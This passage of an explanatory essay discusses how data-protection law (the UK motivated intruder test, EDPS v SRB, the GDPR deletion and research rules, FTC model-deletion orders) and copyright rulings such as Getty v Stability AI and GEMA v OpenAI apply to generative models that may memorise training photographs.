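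Under the UK GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office uses a "motivated intruder" test. The holder asks whether a competent, determined person with ordinary resources, such as the internet and public records, but no specialist skills could identify someone. The office's guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies applies the test to synthetic data too, and warns that a generator may reproduce the records of unusual people too closely. Specialists developed the extraction attacks on image generators, so a holder might pass this test today, but an ordinary intruder can run the attacks once researchers publish their code.

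### Personal data for one holder and not for another

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a related question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the agency replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the names. It then passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them.

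In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that opinions necessarily relate to the person who holds them. It also ruled that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The agency still lost on its duty to inform people, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

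Synthetic chest X-rays might be anonymous for a university that has nothing to compare them with, but personal data for the hospital, which can match a suspicious image to a patient's file. Deleting the originals could then change the legal status of what remains, because the hospital would lose its own means of identification. This is the best legal argument for replacing the originals with a generator. It is weaker for ordinary photographs, because anyone with a face search engine may be able to match a face even after the originals are deleted, and publishing the generator would make its images available to all of them.

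The European Commission tried to write a version of this approach into the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its amendment, information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

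The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states' position keeps the existing definition of personal data. White reports that it also adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could start, and the privacy campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. For now, a holder should rely on the existing definition and the court's reading of it.

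### The duty to delete and the reasons to keep

Under the GDPR, a holder may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing them requires. People can demand erasure when the data are no longer necessary, when they withdraw their consent or when the holder processed the data unlawfully. But the regulation allows longer storage for scientific research with safeguards, and a holder can refuse a request if erasure would seriously impair the research or if the holder needs the data for legal claims.

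The same legislative package may affect how far the research exception reaches. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, and that the Commission's proposal would add a definition to the GDPR. How long a company's laboratory may keep a collection like ImageNet could depend on whether the laboratory fits that definition.

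How useful synthetic images are also affects whether the originals must be deleted. Holders often justify processing by a "legitimate interest", which requires that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose. If a generator could fully replace the photographs, a holder would struggle to justify keeping them. But a laboratory can argue for keeping them, or at least the test set, because replacing them reduces accuracy and synthetic test sets are unreliable.

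Keeping the originals also supports accountability. Without them, nobody can audit the collection or check a published result. The holder cannot search the generator for copies of them again, which the legal test may require as technology changes. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act allows regulators to access the training data as well as the documentation.

A party to a lawsuit may also have to preserve evidence that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including ones that users had deleted. A holder facing a claim over its training images would probably have to keep them too.

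These reasons do not justify leaving the whole collection on a shared drive. An auditor can answer many questions from written records of sources, filtering and test results, without seeing any photographs. For the remaining questions, a holder could keep a sealed copy that a few named people can open, with a fixed deletion date that a lawsuit would suspend. The sealed copy could still leak, so some of the risk that the proposal is meant to remove would remain.

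### What deletion does for someone the generator memorised

Suppose a generator has memorised a photograph of a woman on a beach, and the holder then deletes the dataset. Deletion stops intruders from opening her picture as a file and employees from coming across it, but anyone with the generator and a working extraction method can still recover it from the weights. If the holder has published the generator, deletion gives her almost no protection.

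Deleting the original photographs can leave a person pictured in them worse off. The most reliable way to remove her from the generator is to retrain it without her photograph, which requires the other photographs. The EDPB mentions retraining as one way to remedy unlawful processing. A holder who has deleted all the photographs can only delete the generator or try "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to suppress what it learned from an example.

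She also has to find out whether the model reproduces her data. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model does this and explain how to trigger it, but that helps only people who have already seen it happen. If she still has the photograph, the holder could use it to run a membership test, which would probably work on a model like VAR-d30 but reveal little about many diffusion models. So before deleting the originals, the holder should check the model for memorised pictures and retrain it if there are any.

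### Model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored users' photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The order required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops also required the deletion of models derived from customers' images.

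Under the EDPB's opinion, a holder in the EU may be able to keep a model by proving that it is anonymous. That proof would be irrelevant to these orders. Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it obtained and used the photographs, whether or not anyone could recover a face from the models. The order's wording would also have covered a differentially private generator trained on the same photographs.

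Privacy claims can be deceptive, so it matters how outsiders judge them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in March 2025. The guidelines are voluntary and set no pass mark. Besides epsilon, they direct readers to consider what counts as one record, how much data the holder collected, who can reach the raw data, and whether the software does what the proof assumes. Someone applying the guidelines to this proposal would also have to ask whether the holder had deleted the originals.

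### Courts on whether a model contains copies

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. Both cases concerned copyright, which belongs to the photographer or songwriter, not the person in the picture.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty argued before the High Court in London that the Stable Diffusion model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place there. On 4 November 2025, the judge rejected the "infringing copy" argument because the model's weights do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

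A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction, even though the parameters are only numbers. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover this reproduction. OpenAI had the right to appeal.

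In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The court compared memorisation in a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of a work, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model to the public and the model's outputs.

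The Freelance describes this as a direct contradiction of the London ruling. Some of the difference comes from the evidence, since ChatGPT reproduced GEMA's songs, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the works in dispute. But Stable Diffusion does reproduce some of its training images, and a photographer who owned one of those would bring the London courts a harder case. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That opinion concerns the chatbot's output, not what the model contains.

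The reasoning in the Munich copyright ruling resembles the EDPB's idea that a model's parameters can absorb personal data, but the ruling cannot settle whether a generator is anonymous. Stable Diffusion's portrait of Barack Obama relates to an identified person, even though it matches no training photograph closely enough to count as a copy. Conversely, a model that had memorised a photograph of an empty beach might infringe the photographer's copyright without exposing anyone.
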